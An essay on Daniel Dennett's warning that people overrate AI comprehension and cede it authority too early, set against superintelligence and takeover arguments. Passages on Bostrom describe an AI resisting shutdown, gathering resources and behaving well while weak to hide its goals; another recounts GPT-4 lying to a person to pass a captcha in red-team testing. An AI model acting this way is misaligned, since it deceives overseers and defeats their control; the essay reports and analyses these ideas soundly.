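# Daniel Dennett's warning about over-estimating what AI understands

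## What Dennett wrote, and where

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher and cognitive scientist who taught for five decades at Tufts University and wrote mainly about consciousness, free will and evolution. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he warned that the real danger of artificial intelligence (AI) is that people will overestimate how much their machines understand and give them authority too early. He contrasted this with the more famous fear that machines will outthink people and take control of the future. The warning is one sentence long, but it depends on several terms, some of which Dennett used in his own way.

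### The terms

Dennett used "competence" to mean the ability to do a task well, whether or not the doer understands it. In a workshop talk, he remarked that even insect larvae are competent at tasks whose purpose they do not grasp, according to the workshop's report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). Comprehension is a grasp of what one is doing and why. Dennett thought that it consists of many smaller competences working together, and a heading in the book's fifth chapter reads "Comprehension comes in degrees." He used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for skilled performance by something that does not understand the reasons for what it does. He credited Charles Darwin and the computing pioneer Alan Turing with much the same discovery, that competence can arise without comprehension, as the philosopher Alva Noë explained in New Hampshire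 Public Radio's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017).

A thinking tool is anything that extends human thought, from words and arithmetic to computers. The reviewer in The Economist's *How humans became intelligent* compared such tools to smartphone apps, saying that culture supplied them and that they turned humans into designers who understand what they design. Dennett liked a line by the Swedish scholar Bo Dahlbom, quoted in Philosophy Now's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back by Daniel Dennett*: "you can't do much thinking with your bare brain". On this view, AI systems belong to a very old class of tools.

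Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human cognitive performance in practically every domain. The singularity is the supposed point at which AI surpasses its makers and improves itself beyond their control. Jack Maden's *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (2024) takes its account from the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 described an intelligence explosion in which each generation of machines creates a cleverer one. Dennett's *The Singularity* (2015) defines it as the moment when AI "surpasses its creators in intelligence and takes over the world". This is a stronger claim than Chalmers's because it includes a takeover, and a machine could be far cleverer than people without ruling them.

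### The sentence and its place in the book

Most of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* is about how minds evolved, not about AI. According to Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017), Dennett wanted to explain how minds came to exist and how they can ask and answer that question. His explanation starts with chemistry before life and continues through bacteria and animals to human culture, where words and other habits spread and change in a roughly Darwinian way and equip brains to understand what they are doing. In a *Philosophy in Review* article also titled *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2018), the reviewer called it the story of "the evolution of evolution".

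AI becomes prominent in the fifteenth and last chapter, "The Age of Post-Intelligent Design". Dennett had already used that phrase in a talk, and a blogger transcribed the end of it in *Dennett on de Darwinizing of culture* (2015). Dennett said in the talk that culture had increasingly become the deliberate work of designers who knew what they were after, but that designers in many fields were now exploiting the fact that evolution is cleverer than they are. His examples included genetic algorithms, which are programs that breed and select candidate solutions, and deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data. Post-intelligent design therefore gives people tools that work even though nobody has worked out every step of how they do it.

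The warning appears in the chapter's section "What will happen to us?", at about page 402 of the 2017 hardcover. According to the table of contents at Barnes & Noble, this section starts on page 400 and the next, "Home at last", starts on page 410.

Dennett wrote, "The real danger, I think, is not that machines more intelligent than we are ..." Ceding authority here means letting a system's output settle a matter that a person used to judge.

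Just before this part of the chapter, Dennett discusses whether anyone could build a machine with humanlike comprehension. He grants that it is possible in principle, but calls the task "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult than the cheerleaders have claimed". He says he does not fear "a race of super-intelligent agents destined to enslave us", but is worried about more mundane and more likely things. His examples come from navigation and medicine. After the warning he proposes remedies, one of which is to "expose and ridicule all gratuitous anthropomorphism in systems". Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human qualities, such as understanding or feeling, to something that may lack them.

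*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Gouveia, 2020), a collection of essays by several authors, also reprints the chapter. It is on pages 27 to 62, according to *Publications*, Tufts University's list of Dennett's work. Readers may need to check the edition, because AbeBooks lists a version of the collection without the chapter, which the publisher left out for licensing reasons.

### Earlier versions

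Dennett had raised this worry more than thirty years before the book appeared, in "Can Machines Think?" (1985). He complained there that philosophers, fascinated by the conceptual puzzle in the title, had mostly overlooked its practical importance. He wrote that computers were entering "sensitive social roles", that people were about to make themselves dependent on the machines' cognitive powers, and that "the cost of overestimating them could be enormous".

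That chapter appeared in the collection *How We Know*, and much of it concerns the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a message to an early AI mailing list, summarized Dennett's two conclusions, that the full, unrestricted test is quite strong enough and that weakened versions of it are everywhere. The second conclusion bears directly on the warning, because people who mistake an easy version for the full test will overestimate a machine that passes it. When Dennett described the danger in 1985, though, he wrote of "cognitive powers" as a whole and did not yet separate what a computer can do from what it understands.

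Dennett published a close variant of the 2017 sentence in 2015. That year, the website Edge's annual question asked a large group of scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. In his reply, "The Singularity—an Urban Legend?", Dennett compared the singularity to stories that spread because they are faintly plausible and end with a shudder. He argued that alarm over it distracts people from "a more pressing problem", and wrote that they were "on the verge of abdicating this control to artificial agents that can't think". He had used "on the verge" about much the same step thirty years before. The essay also appeared in print that year, in *What to Think About Machines That Think*.

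Edge's site carries two wordings of the essay's ending. In one, Dennett dismisses the idea of cleverer machines taking over, then writes in a separate sentence: "The real danger is basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence." In the other copy, Edge's *The Singularity*, he makes both points in one sentence and warns of "machines that are basically clueless in almost all regards". The difference matters a little, since a machine that is clueless in almost all regards may still be very good in one. The two-sentence ending circulated from the start, and a blogger quoted it in January 2015 in *Ceding Control to Machines That Can't Think* (2015). The one-sentence copy also has "pealed" where the other has "peeled", so it may well be an uncorrected draft, though nothing on the site settles this.

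Set side by side, the 2015 ending and the 2017 sentence share their frame and differ in the middle.

| Part of the warning | 2015, two-sentence ending | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "The real danger, then, is not" | "The real danger, I think, is not" |
| The danger he sets aside | cleverer machines "usurping our role" | cleverer machines that "will usurp our role" |
| What goes wrong | "basically clueless machines" | "we will over-estimate the comprehension" of the tools |
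| The handover | "being ceded authority" | "prematurely ceding authority to them" |
| The limit | "far beyond their competence" | "far beyond their competence" |

In the 2015 version, Dennett places the fault with the machines, which he calls clueless, and doesn't specify who cedes authority to them. By 2017 he has dropped "clueless" and writes that "we" overrate the tools and hand over authority too soon. The change from "machines" to "thinking tools" also shifts the fault toward people, since a tool has a user who can misuse it.

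The shift is smaller if one reads the whole 2015 essay, where Dennett had already written of "prematurely putting civilization on auto-pilot" and of a human tendency "always to over-endow them with understanding". In 2017 he moved these points from the body of the argument into its most quotable line. The revision still matters. "Clueless" describes the machines of a particular year, and better machines could make it false. The claim that people overestimate a tool can remain true however good the tool becomes, as long as people believe it is better than it is. This claim is also harder to check, because one needs to know both how much the tool understands and how much people think it does.

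### What the sentence claims

Dennett is ranking two dangers, not saying that superintelligence is impossible. In the book, he calls his own scenarios "less dramatic, but much more likely" and puts superintelligence at least fifty years off, which suggests he thought it could happen. His phrase "the real danger" and his 2015 comparison with urban legends can make the other danger sound imaginary. He kept to the same distinction between what is possible and what is likely in a 2019 debate with Chalmers, whose transcript the founder of Edge published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019). There he maintained that conscious AI was possible in principle but that we would not see it.

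Dennett also distinguishes *comprehension* from *competence* in the sentence. People overrate the tools' comprehension, and they give the tools more authority than their competence justifies. Suppose a company has a program that translates contracts very accurately. The managers come to feel that the program understands contracts, and they start letting it decide which ones to sign. They have judged its competence at translation correctly, but they wrongly infer from it that the program understands the business, and so they trust it with a job it cannot do.

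Dennett does not explain in the sentence how the first error leads to the second, and the phrase "prematurely ceding" leaves open whether the handover results from the overestimate or merely accompanies it. His workshop talk suggests a link. He defined intelligence there as the ability to "know what to do when you don't know what to do", and merely applying a problem-solving rule does not qualify. Someone who believes that a tool comprehends its task will expect it to cope when the task changes. But the second error can also occur without the first. A firm may give a program too much authority simply to save on wages, without overestimating what the program understands.

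Dennett also does not object to ceding authority in itself. "Prematurely" implies that there may be a right time for it, and "far beyond their competence" allows for authority within that competence.

Short summaries tend to lose all this. Maden quotes the sentence in full and explains it with some care, but the subtitle of his article states that the real danger of AI "is its incompetence". Dennett expected computers to keep gaining competence, as the reviewer in The Economist noted, but he doubted that genuine comprehension would soon follow. Each improvement in the machines would reduce a danger that came from incompetence, but it may increase the danger of overestimation, because a more impressive tool is easier to overrate.

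Gouveia's introduction to the reprint doesn't mention the chapter's warning. Gouveia fairly reports one of Dennett's arguments in the chapter, that AI is achievable in theory but may never arrive in practice because it would cost too much and teach us too little.

A more common paraphrase makes the warning about dependence. In the piece for New Hampshire Public Radio, Noë described the risk as people coming to rely too much on machines. He was responding to a radio interview, Living on Earth's *Minds, Machines and Evolution*, which the programme had presented as partly about "our increasing dependence on the machines". Dennett did worry about that. In the 2015 essay he saw nothing wrong with handing the drudgery of thought to machines, provided that "we don't delude ourselves" and that we keep our own skills from wasting away. Dependence mostly concerns the second condition, while the 2017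 sentence is about the first. People can depend on a machine without overrating it, as an accountant might with a calculator, or badly overrate a chatbot they have used only once.

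## Dennett's argument for the warning

Dennett worried about tools that work well, so his argument has to explain how good performance leads people into error. It starts with evolution and ends with medical diagnosis. The medical case is the hardest for his argument, because he also thought that doctors would be obliged to use a machine that diagnosed better than they did.

### Skill without understanding

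Darwin's theory attributes the design of living things to natural selection, a process that involves no understanding, rather than to a designer who understands what he is making. Robert MacKenzie Beverley, a hostile critic, complained in 1868 that on this theory one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett accepts the complaint as an accurate summary of the theory.

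Turing did something similar for calculation, as Dennett explained in a 2012 essay for The Atlantic (the blogger Patrick Durusau quotes the passage). "Computers" used to be people, and they had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realized that he could break the work into steps so simple that none required any understanding. A machine that follows the steps gets the right answer without knowing what arithmetic is.

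People can work this way too. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, became expert at controlling dials and levers without knowing that they were enriching uranium. They could run the plant well on an ordinary day, but if something unplanned had happened, they would have had little idea which of their usual habits had become dangerous.

Dennett's examples from computing have the same structure. The psychologist Thomas Landauer built a program that graded student essays more reliably than a human teaching assistant, using only the statistics of the text. Google Translate learned from millions of translations by people who understood both languages. Both programs have real skill, which depends on understanding that people supplied earlier.

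Dennett's argument establishes that good performance does not prove understanding, but not that any particular machine lacks understanding. He could not have drawn that further conclusion, because he thought comprehension was built out of competences, and so a machine with enough of the right ones would comprehend.

### Reading understanding into performance

Among people, skill is a fairly good sign of understanding. Someone who translates a contract well almost certainly knows what a contract is, so we get used to inferring understanding from skill. The inference fails when a machine has acquired the skill in a different way. In 2015 Dennett predicted that the public would keep imagining that any machine capable of the latest AI feat must be "an intelligent agent much like a human being".

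Dennett's standard example was ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. (Dennett's 2015 essay dates it to the early 1970s.) In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what the user typed and rephrasing the sentence as a question. According to a column in Salmagundi, Weizenbaum was dismayed to find computer-literate colleagues locking themselves in rooms for sessions with it. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), Dennett added the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on a restricted Turing test, where simple tricks easily fooled very intelligent people who knew little about programming.

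ELIZA shows that a shallow program can get people to treat it as a listener. Dennett's warning also depends on people letting such a program make decisions for them, and ELIZA is not evidence that they would.

Dennett had a rule against over-estimating understanding, which he framed with animals in mind. If competence alone can explain a behavior, he wrote, "don't indulge in extravagant anthropomorphism". Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, compares this to an older rule by the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan and argues that all such rules rest on strong assumptions about what kinds of minds exist and how they evolved.

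Dennett's argument assumes four levels of creature. Those on the first level have fixed behavior, those on the second learn by trial and error, and those on the third can test an action in an internal model before risking it in the world. Only creatures on the fourth level, which can think about their own models and choose among them, have full comprehension, and Dennett puts only humans there. Clatterbuck agrees that humans are probably alone on the top level, but complains that Dennett doesn't explain how trial-and-error learners became users of internal models.

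That gap matters more for machines than for animals, because engineers can give a system some ability to check its own reasoning without taking it through the stages that evolution took. Dennett's rule is still useful because it puts the burden of proof on the person who says that a program understands. That person should have to point to something the program does that mere skill would not explain. But someone who applies the rule every time will underrate a system that does understand a little.

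### Each handover makes sense

In the 2015 essay, Dennett describes how people gradually hand civilization over to machines through steps that are each "an offer you can't refuse". Only a fool would do large sums with pencil and paper when a calculator is faster and almost perfectly reliable, or memorize train timetables that are on their phone. GPS can't think, but it is much better than its user at keeping track of their location. A much later step is doctors' increasing dependence on diagnostic systems.

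In the 2019 essay, Dennett compared the process, in which "options become obligatory," to our ancestors' loss of the ability to make vitamin C. Most mammals make their own, but primates came to live largely on fruit and lost the ability, which turned fruit from a convenience into a necessity.

People judge each step by comparing it with the step before. A calculator works better than a pencil, so they use the calculator. This comparison leaves out two effects that build up over many steps. When a tool has a good record, people are tempted to ask more of it than its designers intended. They also stop practicing the skill they would need to notice a bad answer. Each effect makes the other worse, since a person who has lost the skill has less reason to doubt the tool and is less able to manage without it.

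In the New Hampshire Public Radio piece, Noë thought this fear was realistic. He noted that even auto mechanics now rely on diagnostic computers, and that a society that lost its electricity would be back in the 19th century without the know-how people had then. But he also pointed out that humans have always depended on technology and, in a sense, have always been part machine. This raises the question of why this dependence should be different if we have survived every earlier one.

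Maden answers with the example of a tractor, which replaces the farmer's labor but still requires the farmer to understand plowing. AI, Maden says, replaces the understanding as well. The example is Maden's own, but it fits Dennett's view with one correction. For Dennett, AI's competence makes the farmer's understanding seem unnecessary but doesn't replace it, because AI has little or no understanding of its own. Once the farmer stops learning, there may be nobody who understands the job, which did not happen with the tractor.

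The line isn't perfectly sharp. A calculator replaces mental labor, though its user still has to know when to multiply. The important question is whether someone can still tell when an answer makes no sense.

### Where authority exceeds competence

Dennett seems to argue against his own warning when he discusses medicine. He says that if IBM's Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, diagnosed better than human experts, using its results would be "morally obligatory", and a doctor who defied it would be inviting a malpractice suit. In the book he compares a doctor who prefers intuition to a far more reliable system with a navigator who crosses the Atlantic without GPS. A critic could reply that this leaves the warning with little content. If we must defer to machines that are better than us, then "premature" authority just means authority for machines that are worse than us,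 which nobody favors.

I think the best reply is that a machine's record covers only the task on which it earned the record.

The obligation Dennett describes concerns "generating diagnoses from available data". Choosing a treatment is a different task because it also depends on what the patient is willing to risk, which a diagnostic record doesn't show. Dennett blurs this distinction when he asks whether you would want your doctor to overrule the machine on "a life-saving choice of treatment".

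He had drawn it more carefully in 1986. That summer he published *Information, Technology, and the Virtues of Ignorance* (Dennett, 1986), and he revised material from it for a November lecture, *The Moral First Aid Manual* (Dennett, 1986). In the lecture, he complained of inflated claims about expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. His main subject was moral theory, but his examples also show when it is reasonable to rely on a tool without understanding it.

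Dennett's example of a tool that deserves trust is the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables that gives the positions of the sun, moon and major stars for every second of the coming year. A sailor can trust it without knowing any astronomy, because the heavens are orderly and the methods work. Weather is harder to predict. A perfect method that took a month to forecast tomorrow's weather would be useless, and forecasters would go back to rules of thumb. Some questions have no agreed answer at all. Dennett asked whether the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island was, all things considered, a good or a bad thing, and said that nobody could yet tell. A responsible doctor therefore has to ask which kind of question the machine is answering. Whether a scan shows a tumor is fairly close to the kind the almanac answers, but whether a frail patient should have surgery is much less so.

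Even within diagnosis, people can give a tool more authority than its competence justifies. Suppose a tool is right in 95% of the kind of cases it was built for and 50% of all others, while a doctor is right in 88% of both. Whether the tool or the doctor is right more often overall depends on how many cases are of the kind the tool wasn't built for.

| Share of cases the tool was not built for | Doctor alone | Always defer to the tool | Defer only where the tool fits |
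|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 90.5% | 94.3% |
| 30% | 88% | 81.5% | 92.9% |

At 10%, a hospital that always defers to the tool does better than one that ignores it, and its managers could truthfully say that the machine beats the doctors. But they would still be giving up almost four correct diagnoses in every hundred. At 30%, always deferring is worse than having no tool. The two policies break even at about 15.6%, where the tool's average falls to the doctor's 88%. The tool is the same in both rows, so a good average at one hospital does not settle how much authority another should give it.

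The last column assumes that the doctor can tell which cases are unusual and is still good at them. These assumptions are close to Dennett's two conditions from 2015, that people do not delude themselves about the tool and that they keep their own skills. In the hospital where 10% of cases are unusual, accuracy falls from 94.3% to 92.4% if the doctor spots only half of them. If she spots them all but is so out of practice that she gets only 60% right, it falls to 91.5%, only slightly better than always deferring to the tool.

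### Dennett's remedies

Dennett wanted people to ridicule needless human touches in software. He also wanted the law to make advertisers admit their products' known gaps, much as drug companies must list side effects. As Maden quotes him, systems that "deliberately conceal their shortcuts and gaps of incompetence" should count as fraudulent, and their makers should go to jail. In the hospital example, such disclosure would help the doctor recognize cases the tool was not built for.

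Makers can disclose only the gaps they know about. To give them a reason to look for others, Dennett proposed in 2019 that the operators of AI systems be licensed and bonded, as pharmacists and crane operators already are. He expected insurers to press makers to search hard for weaknesses. To get a license, an operator would have to pass an inverted Turing test, in which the judge is the one being tested and fails if he or she can't find the system's gaps. The book also suggests strict liability for users, which would hold them responsible for decisions they reach with AI even if they were not careless.

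Dennett predicted plenty of workarounds. He also admitted that the ability to resist treating an apparent person as a person is "an ugly talent", and that many people would find it repugnant to train themselves in it.

Another remedy is to build tools that strengthen their users. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett contrasts a bulldozer, which moves earth while its driver stays weak, with a Nautilus exercise machine, which makes its user stronger. He thought most AI so far was like the bulldozer. His Curricular Software Studio at Tufts tried to make software that would teach students a principle well enough that they could then put the software aside. Of his proposals, only this one directly protects the doctor's own skill. It is also slower, and a hospital that buys a tool to save time may not want one that makes its doctors practice.

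### From honest mistakes to counterfeit people

The 2019 essay, which first appeared as "What Can We Do?" in the collection *Possible Minds*, repeats his earlier worry. Dennett wrote that "we're making tools, not colleagues", and that the great danger was failing to appreciate the difference. He also explained why a machine should not become a colleague. He had once asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. Such a robot is hard to specify because a promise means little from someone who has nothing to lose, and being locked up or dismantled is little deterrent to a robot with a backup copy. If such a machine has the authority to make decisions, nobody can hold it responsible for bad ones.

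The essay also warns of deliberate misuse. Dennett shared the concern of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that some people could use machines to control the rest. Dennett expected AI to produce nearly undetectable forged recordings, and observed that a reputation for credibility is much easier to destroy than to protect.

By May 2023 this had become his main theme. In "The Problem with Counterfeit People", an essay for The Atlantic, he attacked AI systems that pass for people online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the central passage, where he calls such systems "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and says they could destroy economies and human freedom. He wanted to outlaw making them. The word "counterfeit" suggests how the harm would spread. A forged banknote cheats whoever accepts it, and once forgeries are common, people also start to doubt genuine notes.

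*Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) called the essay alarmist and noted how scathing Dennett was about AI companies, given how many of his admirers work in AI. The change was partly one of emphasis, since Dennett already wanted in 2017 to jail people who made AI that impersonates a human being. Still, the two dangers differ, because overestimating a tool does harm when the tool is less capable than people think, while a counterfeit person does harm by passing convincingly as human. It can deceive even people who would never knowingly let a machine decide anything.

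A reasonable objection to Dennett's warning is that human-like systems are useful. People make digital simulations of real people for fun, for marketing and to get more work done, as noted in a reply to Dennett at Philosophical Disquisitions. A conversational manner can also make a program easier to use. Dennett's wording allows for this, since in 2017 he objected only to "gratuitous" anthropomorphism. And most of the benefits don't require deception. A language student can practice on a friendly chatbot while knowing that it is a program.

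Several laws in force in 2026 take this middle course. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned using undisclosed bots to mislead people into buying something or voting a certain way. Since January 2026, it has also required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human.

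These laws are much milder than the ban Dennett wanted, but they address his 2023 worry. They do less about his 2017 worry, since Weizenbaum's colleagues locked the door and talked to ELIZA even though they knew it was a program.

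## The case that more capable machines are the larger danger

People who quote Dennett's warning often use it to dismiss the fear of superintelligence, as Dennett himself had done before them. In 2015 he named Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and David Chalmers as "illustrious converts" to the singularity and answered them with an early version of the warning. In February 2024 Maden wrote that influential people in AI research and government were worried about the singularity but that Dennett "doesn't buy it", and quoted the 2017 sentence to explain why. Maden does not mention that Dennett had already signed a public statement calling the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority.

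### Why Dennett ranked takeover lower

Dennett thought superintelligence was possible but far harder to build than its promoters claimed. On pages 399 and 400 of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he put it at least fifty years away, or 2067 at the earliest. Menuge (2017) noted in *Dennett's Project* that Dennett doubted the predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Dennett wrote that only human beings have "controlled, systematic, foresighted, hypothesis-testing curiosity", and he regarded IBM's Watson as a parasite on human expertise.

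Dennett probably meant the fifty years as a rough way of saying "not soon". In a June 2017 interview with the radio program Living on Earth, he said that conscious machines that treat people like slaves were "hundreds of years away". The two figures don't strictly conflict, since a machine could be superintelligent without being conscious, but he did not explain how he reached either.

In the same interview he called the takeover story harmful because it makes people worry about something remote instead of their present dependence on machines. He also said machines had already taken over "in some regards". He had once told his students a story in which a magic box arrives as a gift from outer space and scientists learn to copy it. Everyone wants one, and soon the whole planet is working to pay for them. He said the story was true except for where the boxes came from.

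### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of the fear that Dennett ranked lower. Its argument starts with an intelligence explosion like the one Chalmers described, in which AI improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. The argument does not require the machines to hate people.

Bostrom then argues that a system's intelligence tells us little about its goals. A brilliant machine could have a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Almost any goal would also give it some of the same intermediate aims. The paperclip machine would have a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. It would also have a reason to acquire money, computers and raw materials, and to stop people from changing its goal. While it was still weak, it would have a reason to behave well, because its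 makers would shut it down if it misbehaved. They could therefore test it thoroughly and still not discover its real goal until it was too powerful to stop. Bostrom called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of such an intelligence explosion.

Several of these steps are open to doubt. Self-improvement might slow down as the easy gains run out, and a trained system might have a jumble of habits rather than one goal that it pursues regardless of the consequences. But Bostrom's danger arises when a machine is more capable than people can control, even if nobody overrates it, whereas Dennett's depends on people believing a machine is more capable than it is.

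### The 2019 debate with Chalmers

Dennett and Chalmers debated superintelligence in Brooklyn in March 2019. According to Brockman's transcript, Dennett opened by saying that he disagreed with almost nothing Chalmers had said. Like Dennett, Chalmers did not expect superintelligence within fifty years.

Dennett compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which engineers could build but never will because it would be expensive and foolish. He put conscious AI in this class, saying it was possible but "we're not going to see it", partly because the world already has plenty of conscious agents and the artificial ones would be "not so wonderful". He estimated that Watson was a fraction of one percent of the way there, and that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work.

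Chalmers objected mainly to Dennett's hope that AI would remain a tool. In Dennett's picture, AI is like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Chalmers called this "a beautiful vision" but doubted that it was realistic. Tesla had already added a button that let the car drive the suggested route itself on some roads. An army might start with software that advises soldiers on targets, but in a serious war it would be under great pressure to let the machine fire because it is faster. When Chalmers asked people at West Point, the US military academy, whether they should prevent superintelligence, they said no, because they would rather have an American one than a Chinese one.

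This is a good answer to the bridge comparison. Half a bridge across the Atlantic is worth nothing, so nobody starts building one, but each small increase in an AI's autonomy is worth money immediately. Companies may therefore end up with a very autonomous machine that none of them set out to build.

Dennett conceded much of this case. If market pressure made genuinely autonomous AI inevitable, he said, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed." He feared that people would give machines "more autonomy than they can handle", which is close to his original warning.

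### Autonomy without interests

Dennett equated autonomy with free will, while Chalmers used the word to mean having a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. Alva Noë had used it in yet another way in a 2017 piece for New Hampshire Public Radio, which responded to the Living on Earth interview. He argued that AI's big problem is autonomy, not intelligence. In his view, even the simplest organism has interests of its own, such as food and survival, while a self-driving car avoids an obstacle only because its designers wanted it to.

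Noë's point counts against the story of a machine that resents its masters and rebels. It is only a weak objection to Bostrom's argument, because his paperclip maker has no interests beyond the goal someone gave it. Such a machine would resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing the job. In a comment on the debate that Brockman published, the philosopher Andy Clark wrote that Chalmers and Dennett had mainly discussed "passive AI minds", which pursue a measure of success people impose on them. He agreed with both men that people must be very careful what they ask of such systems.

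### Whether a takeover needs comprehension

Dennett's own premise that natural selection could design an eagle without understanding anything is awkward for him here, because it suggests that a machine might defeat people without understanding anything either. Chalmers came close to this argument in the debate when he said that for human survival, "what's really going to matter is what those systems can do", and that goals plus the power to achieve them would be enough.

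The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the point to Dennett in a written question. He asked about a middle ground between conscious beings and tools: a program that pursues goals in the real world as competently as AlphaGo plays the board game Go, but is no more conscious than AlphaGo. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems could lack consciousness. He explained that consciousness adds an ability to examine one's own mental states repeatedly, but did not say whether Russell's program would be dangerous.

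Dennett could reasonably reply that Go has fixed rules and AlphaGo could practice on an enormous number of games. No machine can practice taking over the world, and its human opponents would keep doing things it had never seen. A machine without understanding would be like the Oak Ridge workers, who could run the plant only when nothing unusual happened. So a machine would need comprehension to win, which Dennett thought was a long way off.

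But Dennett also held that comprehension is made of competences, so there is no fixed barrier between a very competent machine and one that understands. His reply therefore holds only for a time, and how long depends on how fast machines improve. Things can also harm people without outthinking them, as viruses do. Dennett made this argument in an October 2023 interview, Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*. He said that software that copies itself with small changes will evolve, and he compared the result to feral pigs and bedbugs, which thrive around people without serving our interests. He thought such software already existed and could destroy civilization by destroying trust.

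By 2023, Dennett believed that software could escape human control without understanding anything. Bostrom's scenario requires more of the machine, which has to plan and hide its plans. Its lack of comprehension would protect people only if that kind of planning requires comprehension, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Dennett's complaint about distraction is partly a psychological claim, and researchers have tested it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is fairly good evidence against Dennett's claim as it applies to the public. It doesn't show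 whether legislators and research funders are distracted, since they have limited time and money and sometimes have to choose which risks to address.

The two dangers can also make each other worse. A machine with the wrong goals can do little until someone gives it access to bank accounts or computer systems. People who overrate how well it understands their wishes will give it that access sooner. Dennett's proposals to license operators and hold users strictly liable would slow that process, whichever danger one fears more.

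Dennett's warning conflicts in one respect with the concern about more capable machines. He wanted people to ridicule the pretensions of software. Ridicule corrects overestimation, but a public that has learned to think of machines as clueless may be slow to notice when they become capable of serious harm.

### Losing control to machines that work

Dennett's objection to giving machines authority "far beyond their competence" would not apply if the machines really were better than people at the jobs they took over. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could still lose control of its future in that case, without any machine trying to seize power.

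The argument starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence, even those with no formal power. If AI does most of the work, the need weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The loss of influence also compounds, because companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. A firm or country that refuses to replace people with AI risks falling behind the others.

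Like Dennett, Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual handover in which every step makes sense at the time. Dennett expected people to suffer because the machines would fail at jobs they did not understand, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the machines to do the jobs well and people to suffer because they are no longer needed.

A 2017 post on the blog On Memetics, *Daniel Dennett on machine intelligence*, made a cruder version of this objection to Dennett. It argued that keeping machines as slaves would not work once they became much more intelligent than people, because humans would be "functionally redundant" and would eventually mostly disappear. A commenter replied, fairly, that Dennett wanted to steer the evolution of machines, not stop it. The post does not explain how redundancy would lead to disappearance, but *Gradual Disempowerment* explains much of this.

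People who control obedient machines could still tell them to protect human interests, and citizens could vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. That might work if they act while their votes still count and if rival countries do not undercut them. Dennett's preferred remedy, tools that strengthen their users, would help less here than in his own scenario. A doctor who keeps her skills can catch a machine's mistakes, but those skills will not save her job if the machine makes fewer mistakes than she does and costs less.

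### The extinction statement

In May 2023 Dennett signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It is a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Chalmers, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

Dennett's signature is hard to reconcile with his earlier comparison of the singularity to an urban legend. Someone who thinks a danger is imaginary, or that talking about it does harm, does not ask the world to give it the same priority as nuclear war. But the statement gives no date and doesn't explain how extinction would happen, so people with very different fears could sign it. Dennett had published his essay on counterfeit people the same month and may have had them in mind when he signed.

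His October 2023 interview with Tufts Now supports that reading. He called himself an alarmist, but he said the most pressing problem was the destruction of human trust, and he did not mention superintelligence. However, he admitted that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me". This is significant because he had based his ranking on expecting AI to advance slowly.

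Dennett also told a story about OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. In his version, the model apparently worked out that it was being tested, evaded control and lied to a person to get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the model did lie, but in an exercise set up by outside testers, who found it ineffective at copying itself or avoiding shutdown. Dennett had credited the model with more understanding than the testers reported, which is the mistake he warned about. His repeating a story about a machine escaping its makers also suggests that he had come to take loss of control much more seriously, though he never said that he now considered superintelligence the greatest danger.

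### His forecast and the record to 2026

Fewer than ten of Dennett's fifty years had passed by December 2026, so his forecast has not failed, but the reason he gave for it has held up less well. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to settle since 1859. In 2019 Dennett said that nobody even knew how to turn Watson into an agent, but AI agents, which act on their own to do things like run code or make purchases, are now ordinary commercial products.

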